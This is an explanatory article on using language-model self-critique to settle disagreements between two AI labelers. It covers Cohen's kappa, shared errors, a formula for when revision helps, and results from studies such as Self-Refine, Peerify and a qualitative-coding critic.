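# Using model self-critique to settle disagreements between AI labelers

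## What a disagreement between two AI labelers contains

An AI labeler is a language model that assigns labels to items under written instructions. An item might be a forum post, a pair of chatbot answers or a passage from a company's accounts, and the label usually comes from a short fixed list. People used to do most of this work, but developers and researchers now give much of it to models, which are faster and cheaper. As a check, they often run two models on the same items. When the models disagree, somebody has to decide which label to keep. One inexpensive option is self-critique, in which the labeler assesses its own earlier label in writing, then keeps or changes it. Self-critique may make disputed labels more accurate, or it may mainly make the two labelers agree, depending largely on what the disagreements contain.

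In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Another model often does the marking. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, examines two open datasets labeled this way. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated 61,000 pairs for UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated 270,000 for the Tülu 3 preference mixture. Anthropic has its model Claude rank possible responses using a written constitution, and can train later versions of Claude on the rankings.

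Safety teams use model labels as filters. The model described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) takes a written policy and a piece of content, and outputs a verdict with its reasoning. Model labels are also used to grade other models. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, originally used GPT-4.1 to decide whether each answer met each criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building clinical models, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench with a different grader. The model's score on one part of the test was 6.4 points below OpenAI's published figure, a gap the paper attributes to the grader.

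Papers also call the labeler an annotator, a coder or a judge. Checking whether a labeler is right requires a reference label, which is the label that counts as correct. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), reference labels ideally come from expert consensus or extensive quality control, but more commonly come from the pooled answers of several annotators, because experts are expensive. A reference label is correct only relative to a given set of instructions and evidence. Some items have no single right label, which may be why *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed most on texts that people also disagree about.

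An item is disputed when the two labelers give it different labels. Adjudication is any procedure that gives a disputed item one final label, such as tossing a coin or asking a third model or a person.

### Five kinds of item

If labelers A and B both label the same 1,000 items, and every item has a reference label, each item falls into one of five groups. The counts are hypothetical.

| Group | Items | What an observer without reference labels sees |
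|---|---|---|
| Agreed and right | 740 | agreement |
| Agreed and wrong | 60 | agreement |
| Only A right | 90 | dispute |
| Only B right | 80 | dispute |
| Neither right | 30 | dispute |

A is right on 740 + 90 items, or 83.0%, and B on 740 + 80, or 82.0%. The simplest way to settle the 200 disputes is to take A's label every time, which leaves accuracy at 83.0%. Tossing a coin gives 82.5% on average. A perfect chooser, which picks the right label whenever either labeler has it, gets 910 items right, or 91.0%.

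So choosing between the two labels can raise accuracy by at most eight percentage points. To improve accuracy at all, a chooser has to pick correctly in more than 90 (about 53%) of the 170 disputes where one labeler is right. A chooser that picks correctly in 70% of them gets 119 right and brings overall accuracy to 85.9%.

No method that only chooses between the two labels can correctly label the 30 items that both labelers got wrong. A method that can produce a third label raises the ceiling to 94.0%. Both labelers can be wrong in a disagreement only when there are at least three possible labels, because one of two opposing answers to a yes/no question with a definite answer must be right.

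That leaves the 60 shared errors, where A and B give the same wrong label. Because the labels match, these items never go to adjudication. The example's rate of shared errors is plausible. A and B are both wrong on 90 items and give the same wrong label on two thirds of them, while *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that pairs of vision-language models, when both were wrong, picked the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time.

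Suppose A adopts B's label on all 200 disputes. Agreement rises from 80% to 100%, but A's accuracy falls by a point to 82.0%, the same as B's. Someone who tracked only the agreement rate would mistake this for a large improvement.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The raw agreement rate in the example is 80%. Raw agreement flatters labelers who use one label nearly all the time, because they would often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. Write *Po* for the observed share of agreement and *Pe* for the share that chance alone would produce. Then

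kappa = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*).

*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates *Pe* by multiplying A's share of each label by B's share of the same label and adding the products. Kappa is 1 when the labelers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is excluded.

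Suppose the labels in the example are "allowed", "borderline" and "forbidden", and both labelers use them on 50%, 30% and 20% of the items. *Pe* is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and kappa is 0.42 / 0.62, or about 0.68. If both labelers had instead used "allowed" on 85% of the items, "borderline" on 10% and "forbidden" on 5%, with the same 80% raw agreement, *Pe* would be 0.735 and kappa about 0.25.

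The skewed case occurs in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), where three models judged whether answers met a criterion called Resource. Nearly every label was "false", so raw agreement was high, but kappa was low because the models did not mark the same few answers "true". The paper cites a kappa of 0.60 as one industry standard for strong agreement among people. Calderon and colleagues are less comfortable with such cutoffs and point out that there is no established criterion for deciding from such a score whether a model can replace human annotators.

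A deeper problem is that kappa, like raw agreement, is calculated only from the labelers' own labels, not the reference labels. If the 740 and the 60 in the example were swapped, the labelers would be wrong on nearly everything they agreed about, but kappa would not change as long as the label shares stayed the same.

### The shared errors

Gun (2026) derives this formally in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* and then looks for the errors. Gun models each labeler's output as the correct value plus two errors, one shared by all the labelers and one specific to that labeler. Subtracting one labeler's output from another's cancels the correct value and the shared error, so the rate of disagreement can depend only on the labeler-specific errors.

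For the test, four open-weight models read the same selected passages from 15,600 annual reports by US companies. They had to flag any report that stated a numerical debt covenant, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings for the borrower. Gun then changed a rule that all four shared, which set whether covenants in attached debt contracts counted or only those in the body of the report. Counting the attachments raised the share of reports that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed disagreement between any two models by at most 0.3 points. Chance-corrected agreement rose slightly for every pair when measured by kappa and fell for every pair when measured by Gwet's AC1.

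To find out how often the labelers were wrong when they all agreed, Gun had two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read a sample of the reports in full. They found a covenant in 16 of the 220 reports that all four labelers had marked as having none. Gun weighted the sample to the whole population, added 50 misses already known from another test, and estimated that 5.2% of the unanimous "no covenant" labels were wrong (95% interval 2.5 to 9.2%).

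All 16 misses came from rules that the four models had inherited from the pipeline. In five cases, the passages the pipeline had selected did not contain the covenant. In another, all four models extracted the covenant correctly, but the sentence ran across a page break, and their quotations left out the page number and header in the middle. A checking rule that required an exact match then rejected all four records. Self-critique would not have recovered this covenant, because the labelers had made no mistake.

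The readers behind the 5.2% were language models too, and Gun concedes that their agreement can't show that the labels they share are correct. The figure also depends heavily on the definition of a covenant, and drops to about 1% if only plain tests that a borrower must keep meeting count. Still, a much smaller case with human experts gave a similar result. Two models judged whether 100 replacement quotations kept the meaning of the originals, and they agreed on 86. On six of those 86, or 7%, both experts chose a different label from the models, which is close to the 60 in 800 of the example.

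In Gun's sample, the readers found a covenant in 48 of 60 reports on which the four models split. Answering "yes" whenever the models disagreed would have been right on 80% of those reports, with no critique, judge or discussion. Simple rules like this are a fairer baseline for adjudication than a coin toss.

### When revision helps

Self-critique can change a label in either direction, so two rates matter. The beneficial revision rate, *b*, is the share of initially wrong labels that revision makes right. The harmful revision rate, *h*, is the share of initially right labels that revision makes wrong. Suppose a labeler starts out right on a share *a* of the disputed items. It keeps *a*(1 − *h*) of its right labels and repairs (1 − *a*)*b* of the wrong ones, so that

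accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*.

Revision changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*, so it helps only when (1 − *a*)*b* is larger than *ah*. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula in slightly different notation, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses it to explain why the same revision behavior can raise accuracy in one setting and lower it in another.

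In the running example, A is right on 90 of 200 disputes, so *a* is 0.45. If *h* is 10% and *b* is 30%, revision breaks 9 of A's right labels and repairs 33 of its wrong ones. A is then right on 114 disputes, and overall accuracy rises from 83.0% to 85.4%. If *h* is 40% and *b* is 20%, revision breaks 36 right labels and repairs 22 wrong ones, so A is right on only 76 disputes and overall accuracy falls to 81.6%.

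Rearranging the condition shows that revision helps when *a* is below *b* / (*h* + *b*). With the favorable rates (*h* at 10%, *b* at 30%), that break-even point is 0.75. A's accuracy is well below it on the disputed items but above it, at 83%, on the full set of 1,000. If A revised all 1,000 labels at those same rates, it would break 83 right labels and fix 51 wrong ones, and its accuracy would drop to 79.8%. This is a reason to use disagreement as the trigger for revision. A labeler is unusually likely to be wrong on disputed items, so revising them offers more errors to fix and puts fewer right labels at risk. The argument assumes that *h* and *b* are the same on disputed items as elsewhere, which is doubtful. A labeler may give up a right answer more easily on an item hard enough to split two labelers.

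Repeating the revision moves accuracy toward the break-even point but not past it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models the chance of a right answer to a single question over many rounds and finds that, if the two rates stay fixed, this chance converges on *b* / (*h* + *b*). With the favorable rates, A's accuracy on its disputes would rise from 45% to 57%, 64% and 69% over three rounds, and eventually level off at 75%. A labeler that started at 90% would fall to the same 75%.

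Two cases from Zhang's measurements show the role of *a*. When Llama-3.1-70B reconsidered its answers to 3,270 yes/no reading questions, it corrected 122 of its errors (35.0%) and changed 159 right answers to wrong ones (5.4%). Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had initially been right 89% of the time. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, working on grade-school mathematics problems, also corrected 35.0% of its errors. It changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, 19.1%, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points, from only 17.4%.

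That starting figure may be too low. Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the closely related Llama 3 8B on the same type of problem. Part of the gain may therefore come from first answers that were cut short or in the wrong format, and owe little to any critique. Zhang warns that the way a program extracts and applies the answers can change the measured result.

### Peerify, a case with a human arbiter

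Most published descriptions of labeling pipelines include little about what the labelers disagreed on. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It presents a dataset for testing whether software can check the claims reviewers make about scientific papers. The researchers extracted 800 such claims from reviews for two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024. A typical claim is that a paper includes no ablation study (a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter). Each claim needed one of four labels: supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined.

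Given identical prompts, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently labeled every claim twice, once from the authors' reply to the reviewer and once from the manuscript. Wherever their labels differed, a human arbiter saw the claim, the source material and both labels. The researchers hid which model had produced each label and randomized the order for each claim, so the arbiter could not favor a known model or habitually choose the first option. The arbiter could pick either label or write in another, and that decision was final.

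| | Labels from the authors' reply | Labels from the manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 480 of 800 (60.0%) | 459 of 800 (57.4%) |
| Disputed | 320 | 341 |
| GPT-5-mini upheld | 158 (49.4%) | 168 (49.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 upheld | 136 (42.5%) | 137 (40.2%) |
| Neither upheld | 26 (8.1%) | 35 (10.3%) |

The verdicts in the manuscript column add up to 340, one short of the number of disputes, and the paper doesn't account for the missing claim.

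Neither model's label was a good default in the 320 disputes over the authors' replies. Always choosing GPT-5-mini's label would have settled about half of them correctly. A perfect chooser would have settled 294 correctly, which is 136 more, or 17% of the entire dataset. This possible gain is about twice that in the 1,000-item example, mostly because these labelers disagreed twice as often. The revision formula also becomes simple here because *a* is so close to one half. GPT-5-mini would become more accurate by reconsidering its disputed labels if it corrected wrong ones at a higher rate than it changed right ones to wrong, and less accurate otherwise.

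Part of the disagreement was systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the more conservative labeler, and often gave the label "partially supported" or "not supported" where GPT-5-mini gave "supported". Two labelers with different thresholds will disagree on many items, and a clearer definition of "partially supported" might settle many of these disputes at once.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also report that factual claims went to arbitration more often than matters of opinion (41.4% against 38.2%). They suggest that the labelers were finding different passages in a long manuscript. That explanation does not fit well, because the labelers in this run read only the authors' reply, not the manuscript. The gap is also about one standard error wide, so it may be due to chance.

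The labelers agreed about the authors' reply on 480 claims, and those labels became final without going to the arbiter. In a separate audit, two people labeled 300 claims from the dataset by hand, and the dataset's labels matched theirs on 271, or 90.3%. Only three of the 29 mismatches were reversals between "supported" and "not supported". The researchers reported the audit results separately for factual claims and opinions, but not by whether the labelers had agreed, so the number of shared errors among the 29 is unknown.

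## Asking a labeler to critique and revise its own label

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues sent 661 disputes to a person. A cheaper option is to ask the labeler to check its own work on each disputed item, without showing it the other labeler's answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the labeler also gets no new evidence, tools or outside opinion.

### The procedure

Suppose a moderation policy forbids threats against a particular person, classes other violent language as borderline and allows everything else. One labeler marks the post "People who talk in cinemas should be thrown in the sea" as forbidden, while another marks it as borderline. The first labeler works through three prompts, the first of which produced the disputed label:

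1. "Apply the policy below to this post. Quote the words that matter most, explain how the policy applies to them, then answer allowed, borderline or forbidden."
2. "Below are the policy, the post, and a proposed label with its reasons. The label may be right or wrong. Check the reasons against the policy and the post. Report a problem only if you can point to the words that show it. Do not give a new label yet."
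3. "Below are the policy, the post, the proposed label and a review of it. Give a final label. Keep the proposed label unless the review identifies a specific mistake."

Asking the labeler for reasons gives the critique something to check. In this example, the labeler might have written that the post threatens moviegoers, and a useful critique would point out that the policy requires a particular person and the post doesn't name one. Asking for reasons may also improve the first label, so a fair test of the critique has to ask for them with the first label. The third prompt sets how strong the case for changing the label must be.

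The neutral wording of the second prompt resembles that of a prompt Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. Their prompt tells the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong. For some tasks they dropped the separate critique and asked for a review and a final answer in one prompt. Models can revise far too often. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

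Self-critique may leave the dispute unsettled. The labeler can keep its label or move to a third one, and if both labelers review their work separately, they can swap labels and still disagree. The method therefore needs a fallback, such as a default labeler or a person. Withholding the other labeler's answer does prevent the labeler from reaching agreement by deferring, but the two may still converge on the same wrong label, for instance if the policy is misleading.

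### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known early version of the method in *Self-Refine*. A model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and uses the feedback to rewrite the answer, for up to four rounds. The researchers tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The gains were largest on open-ended writing. When GPT-4 wrote replies in a conversation, the refined reply beat the original in 74.6% of comparisons. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critique step was the weak point on math. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the problems wrong, but when asked for feedback it reported no problems in 94% of cases.

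Labeling is more like the math problems than like revising a reply. Almost any sensible feedback improves a reply, because it can always be a little warmer or clearer. But a label from a fixed list is either right or wrong, so changing a right label makes it wrong.

The content of the feedback also mattered. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback.

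### The 2023 challenge

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the same idea on questions with definite answers. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in front of it. Accuracy mostly fell:

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
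| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, grade-school math | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each test, so its smaller losses could be chance. GPT-3.5's drop on the commonsense questions was too large to be chance. Those questions are multiple choice, so they resemble labeling more than the other tests do. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it toward another option.

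They also explained why earlier papers had reported gains. Two of those papers used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. A model that stops as soon as it is right can never change a right answer to a wrong one, so its harmful revision rate is zero. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the same commonsense questions.

One Self-Refine task was to write text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use every one. The feedback prompt then had the model identify the missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision, compared with the 67.0 that Self-Refine had reached after revision. Revising this better first answer lowered the score to 75.1. In labeling, the equivalent mistake would be to give the labeler a short instruction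 at first and the full policy only when it checks its work.

The wording of the critique prompt also made a large difference. One round of review lowered Llama 2's accuracy on the math problems from 62.0% to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, depending on which of three similar prompts it received.

### Tasks on which revision helps

Later results are more favorable, at least on some tasks. In June 2026, Stav and colleagues reported tests of five models on logic puzzles, expert-level questions and word games. Averaged over the models, self-correction improved results on every benchmark. It helped most on a puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying every clause of a logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, because the model can go through the clauses one at a time. Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%, and hardly any right answers became wrong.

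On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the picture was mixed. The published shares of changed answers give the following revision rates:

| Model | Accuracy before | Beneficial revision rate | Harmful revision rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8% | 12% | 35% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
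| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 27% | 23% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's overall accuracy barely changed after the critique, even though a quarter of its answers switched between right and wrong, so looking only at accuracy would suggest that the critique had done nothing. One can also infer little from how a model revises its answers on a single task. On the logic formulas, the same model improved from 76% to 94% and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

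Stav and colleagues then examined which kinds of task benefit from self-correction. Two language models scored each of the benchmark's 23 subtasks on how easy it is to verify an answer and how much reasoning it takes. The average gain from self-correction rose with both scores (rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.54). Grid-style logic puzzles gained 16.2 points, while identifying sarcasm lost 3.4 and recommending movies lost 4.3. With about 40 questions per subtask, losses of that size could be chance, but the pattern across all 23 is harder to attribute to chance. That pattern is discouraging for labeling, much of which involves judging tone or intent.

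Part of the measured gain may come from differences between the prompts. On the benchmark's open-ended questions, the first prompt told the model that it was a "precise short-answer engine", while the later prompts asked it to examine and write out reasoning. A first prompt that asked for more reasoning might have produced some of the same improvement.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, October 2025), a benchmark, also reported gains, averaged over several models. Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%, but added only 1.1 points on commonsense questions. Another method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy on the commonsense questions by 16.1 points when used without its usual outside tools. The large GPQA gain is somewhat suspect because the starting accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing, given that GPQA questions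 normally have four options. This suggests a problem with how the models gave their first answers or how the researchers scored them.

On three hard datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones when it used Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that test its own answer. Revision raises accuracy when it corrects more answers than it spoils, so a labeler with those rates would gain on any set of items where it started below about 84% accuracy. That would include most sets of disputed items.

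### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

A critique can fail because the model doesn't notice the mistake, or because it notices but still can't produce the right answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these failures separately. Three older models each attempted 500 grade-school math problems, and Li gave each model back only its wrong solutions. In one test, the model had to say whether the solution was correct. In another, it had to check the solution and fix any errors, either with no help or after first trying to locate the faulty step.

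| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognized as wrong | Corrected | Corrected after locating the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it recognized, probably because when asked to check a solution, the model solves the problem again, and the second attempt sometimes succeeds even if it found nothing wrong with the first. With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, it corrected 61% of the errors.

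Li draws two stronger conclusions that the data support less well. Li concludes that stronger models correct fewer of their errors because the errors they still make are deeper, but this rests on DeepSeek-Chat correcting 5 of 30 (95% interval 6 to 35%). Li also concludes that locating the error hurts every model, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected more errors with its own hints (8 of 30). Because Li tested only wrong solutions, a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% on recognizing errors, and the experiment can't measure how often the models would have changed correct solutions to wrong ones.

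Where an error appears in the conversation can also decide whether a model corrects it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, first released in July 2025, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. The "blind spot" compares how often the model reached the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in its own answer / accuracy when the error is in the user's message).

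A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. These models were often able to correct their errors, since adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which are mostly polished answers and rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it.

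The 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui inserted, many of them obvious. When the models were shown their own real errors as part of the user's message, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. So moving an error out of the model's own answer helps, but the models still miss most real errors. Self-critique as described above already has this benefit, because the second prompt presents the label as something to review.

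Small models may be unable to write a useful critique even when they are given the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the right answer. Each model then wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer, and used the hint in a second attempt. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall, but it rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Longer hints tended to bring smaller gains, often because they were repetitive or off topic.

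### Experiments on labels

Most of these experiments used puzzles and exam questions. In some labeling studies, such as *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), the critic receives rules that researchers wrote after examining earlier errors. Two other labeling studies come closer to plain self-critique.

Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet label 1,881 messages from tutors to students in online math sessions. The 11 labels included "giving hint" and "giving praise". Each model then reviewed its own labels against the codebook and either kept or revised them. Average kappa with the reference labels doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. Agreement improved most on labels that depend on the tutor's intent. When a different model did the checking, average kappa reached only 0.44.

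This is the most encouraging result for self-critique as a labeling method, but the reference labels are a concern. One of the researchers and Gemini first labeled everything separately. Where they agreed, that label became the reference. An outside reviewer chose between their labels on the other 501 items, siding with Gemini 53% of the time. Gemini's original labels therefore matched the reference on about 88% of items. This seems inconsistent with the experiment's low kappa before self-checking, when no model did consistently better than the others. Kappa averaged over 11 labels gives rare ones a lot of weight, which may explain some of the gap. The experiment's first pass may also have been unusually weak, and the self-check may mostly have recovered what a better first pass would have produced. The reported averages also seem inconsistent. With Gemini at 0.77 and GPT-5 at 0.73 after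 self-checking, an overall mean of 0.64 implies about 0.42 for Claude, but the paper puts all three above 0.60.

The advantage of self-checking over checking by another model may not hold in general. *ACT as Human* (2025), a study of labeling text and images, found that checking by another model worked better, and suggests that a model checking its own work tends to favor it.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose the better of two answers, the kind of label used in preference training. Each model gave a verdict, critiqued it for signs of a named bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and then judged again. Results improved in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's score on length bias rose from 94.0% to 98.6%.

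Naming the bias helped the judge a lot in some of these tests. To test for deference to authority, the researchers added invented citations only to the wrong answer. A judge told to distrust citations could find the right answer without knowing anything about the subject. In ordinary data, though, an answer with citations is often the better one.

A critique that asked only about "any systematic bias" avoids this problem. Averaged over the seven tests, it improved Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 for the critique that named the bias, though Yin and colleagues call it nearly as effective. Most of the 1.8-point gain came from two tests, one of which measured whether the judge gave the same verdict when the answers swapped places, which a judge can do even when its verdict is wrong.

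For authority bias, a warning before the first verdict worked much better than a critique afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose wrongly in 106 of 500 cases. The critique fixed 28 of these, and the warning fixed 62. In its critique, the model typically noted that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. If someone already knows what a labeler tends to get wrong, it is probably best to say so in the first prompt.

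Yin and colleagues also tested whether the judge model judged its own verdicts more leniently. They described the same verdict either as the model's own or as another model's, and results differed by at most 0.8 points. This is compatible with Tsui's blind spot because Tsui moved the error from one part of the conversation to another, while Yin and colleagues kept the verdict in the same place and changed only its stated source.

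### Models trained to reason

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning often includes checks and second thoughts, so fewer errors should remain for an added critique to catch. Tsui found a small blind spot in such models, and sometimes a negative one. Tie and colleagues found little improvement for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, but another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, gained on most of their datasets. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan found equal gains in small models with and without reasoning training.

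Gemini 3 Pro gained only about a point on each part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. On the multiple-choice questions, the gain was small mainly because the model had few errors to fix. It corrected 25% of them, about the same rate as the best of the weaker models. On the open-ended questions, it corrected only around 9% of its errors, so those seem to have been harder to correct.

However, the checks inside a model's reasoning are often superficial. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of what reasoning models write after reaching a first answer only confirms it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examined reasoning about moral verdicts, a task closer to labeling than mathematics is. When QwQ-32B checked its verdict, 94.8% of the checks were shallow reconsideration, and only 1.2% involved correcting itself. A Claude model corrected itself in 21.2% of its checks.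 A critique could therefore help a reasoning model if it raises something the original reasoning never considered. A bare request to check again seems less likely to help.

### Labeling again as a control

If self-critique makes a labeler more accurate, the critique may have found real mistakes, or the labeler may simply have benefited from another try. To tell these apart, one can compare self-critique with independent repeats that use the same number of model calls. The procedure above takes three calls, so the control runs the first prompt three times, each in a fresh conversation, and takes the majority label. The model's output needs some randomness, or the repeats will be nearly identical. If there are more than two possible labels, the control also needs a rule for three-way splits.

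For a yes/no item that the labeler gets right with probability *p* on each try, the majority of three is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Taking the majority of three independent labels raises the chance of a correct label from 70% to 78% on an item the labeler usually gets right, but lowers it from 30% to 22% on one it usually gets wrong. Voting reinforces the labeler's usual answer, so it removes occasional slips and entrenches consistent misreadings. If critique offers something that voting doesn't, it should be in correcting those consistent misreadings.

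The control is especially important for disputed items, because disputes arise partly by chance. Suppose A labels a certain kind of item correctly on 80% of tries, and B always gets it right. On 100 such items, they will disagree on about 20, and A will be wrong on all of them. Two more independent labels from A would both be right on about 13 of the 20, which is enough to outvote the first label. A critique that fixed 13 of these disputes would have an impressive-looking beneficial revision rate of 65%, but would have done no better than asking A for two more labels.

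Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which copies of a model critique each other's answers, with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers. With nine responses each on grade-school math, debate reached 83.0% and the majority vote reached 88.2%. They did not run this comparison for a single model critiquing itself, but they recommend it for any new self-correction method.

The later studies mostly leave out a comparison with majority voting. In the benchmark from Tie and colleagues, Chain-of-Verification used 2,019 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per math problem and got 75.0% right, while a single plain answer used 791 tokens and got 68.5% right. Two or three plain answers would have used about as many tokens as Chain-of-Verification, but the benchmark doesn't include a majority vote among them. Stav, Ahtisham, Yin and their colleagues didn't test one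 either, so repeated labeling might also have produced some of the gains they credit to self-critique.

The extra calls could also go to other models. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which labeled harmful election posts, found that majority votes generally agreed better with human labels than single models did, particularly when the models came from different families. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that voting across models raised agreement with individual human coders by an average of 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. It cautions that the extra agreement need not mean more accurate labels, because a majority can override an equally defensible minority reading.

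## Giving the critique rules, evidence or training

A labeler that reviews its own work without new information relies on the same instructions, item and tendencies that produced the label. A critique is more likely to help when it draws on something the first pass lacked, such as a list of the labeler's common mistakes, a document it hadn't read, or the result of running some code. Developers can also change a model's tendencies by training it to write better critiques.

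### A critic with a list of known errors

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin and colleagues describe in detail how they built a critic around such a list. They were studying how senior members of the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that oversees open-source software, decide whether a new project has passed its probation. GPT-4o read 3,149 emails from these discussions and answered yes or no for each of six codes, or themes an email might touch on. One code marks emails that comment on how well a project's mentors are doing. The model got a separate prompt for each code and had to give a short reason with each answer.

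GPT-4o did well on a test set of 120 emails that two experts had labeled, but it labeled too many emails positive in the full collection. One of the researchers audited 60 positive labels for each code, 360 in all, and found that between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the code. Nearly all the errors were of two types. Some were misinterpretations, in which the model ignored part of the code's definition, often an explicit exclusion. Others involved what the researchers call meta-discussion, in which the email's writer argued about a criterion without applying it. For example, a writer might ask whether a licensing rule is written down anywhere without claiming that the project follows or breaks it.

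The critic was a second call to GPT-4o. It received the code's definition, the email and the reason from the first call, along with a prompt that described the two error types. The researchers instructed it to overturn a label only if none of the grounds for it held up. An email can contain several grounds for the same code, and without this rule the critic tended to reject a label as soon as it found one bad reason. They eventually put the rule in the prompt twice, but the critic still sometimes broke it. They also dropped an early version built as a rigid decision tree because it seemed to distract the model. For two codes, they added warnings about particular mistakes to avoid.

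The critic reviewed only the four codes with the most errors. The published rates imply these counts for the audited labels:

| Code | Wrong labels among 60 positives | Wrong labels the critic removed | Right labels the critic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor Engagement | 32 | 27 | 7 of 28 |
| Technical and Market | 28 | 21 | 2 of 32 |
| Cultural Alignment | 16 | 12 | 3 of 44 |
| Policy Compliance | 12 | 7 | 0 of 48 |
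| Community Vitality | 7 | no review | no review |
| Corporate Involvement | 5 | no review | no review |

Across the four codes, the critic removed 67 of 88 wrong labels and 12 of 152 right ones, for a beneficial revision rate of 76% and a harmful rate of 8%. The yes/no format helps because a critic that spots a wrong label has also found the right one. At those rates, the critic improves any set of positives that is less than about 91% right. The positives for the two skipped codes were 88% and 92% right, so skipping them sacrificed little accuracy.

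More than half of the correct labels that the critic rejected were for Mentor Engagement. The prompt's instruction for that code, to be "particularly suspicious" of writers who mention being mentors, may have made the critic too strict. On Policy Compliance, it made the opposite mistake and accepted five of the 12 wrong labels, perhaps because arguing about a rule can look much like invoking it.

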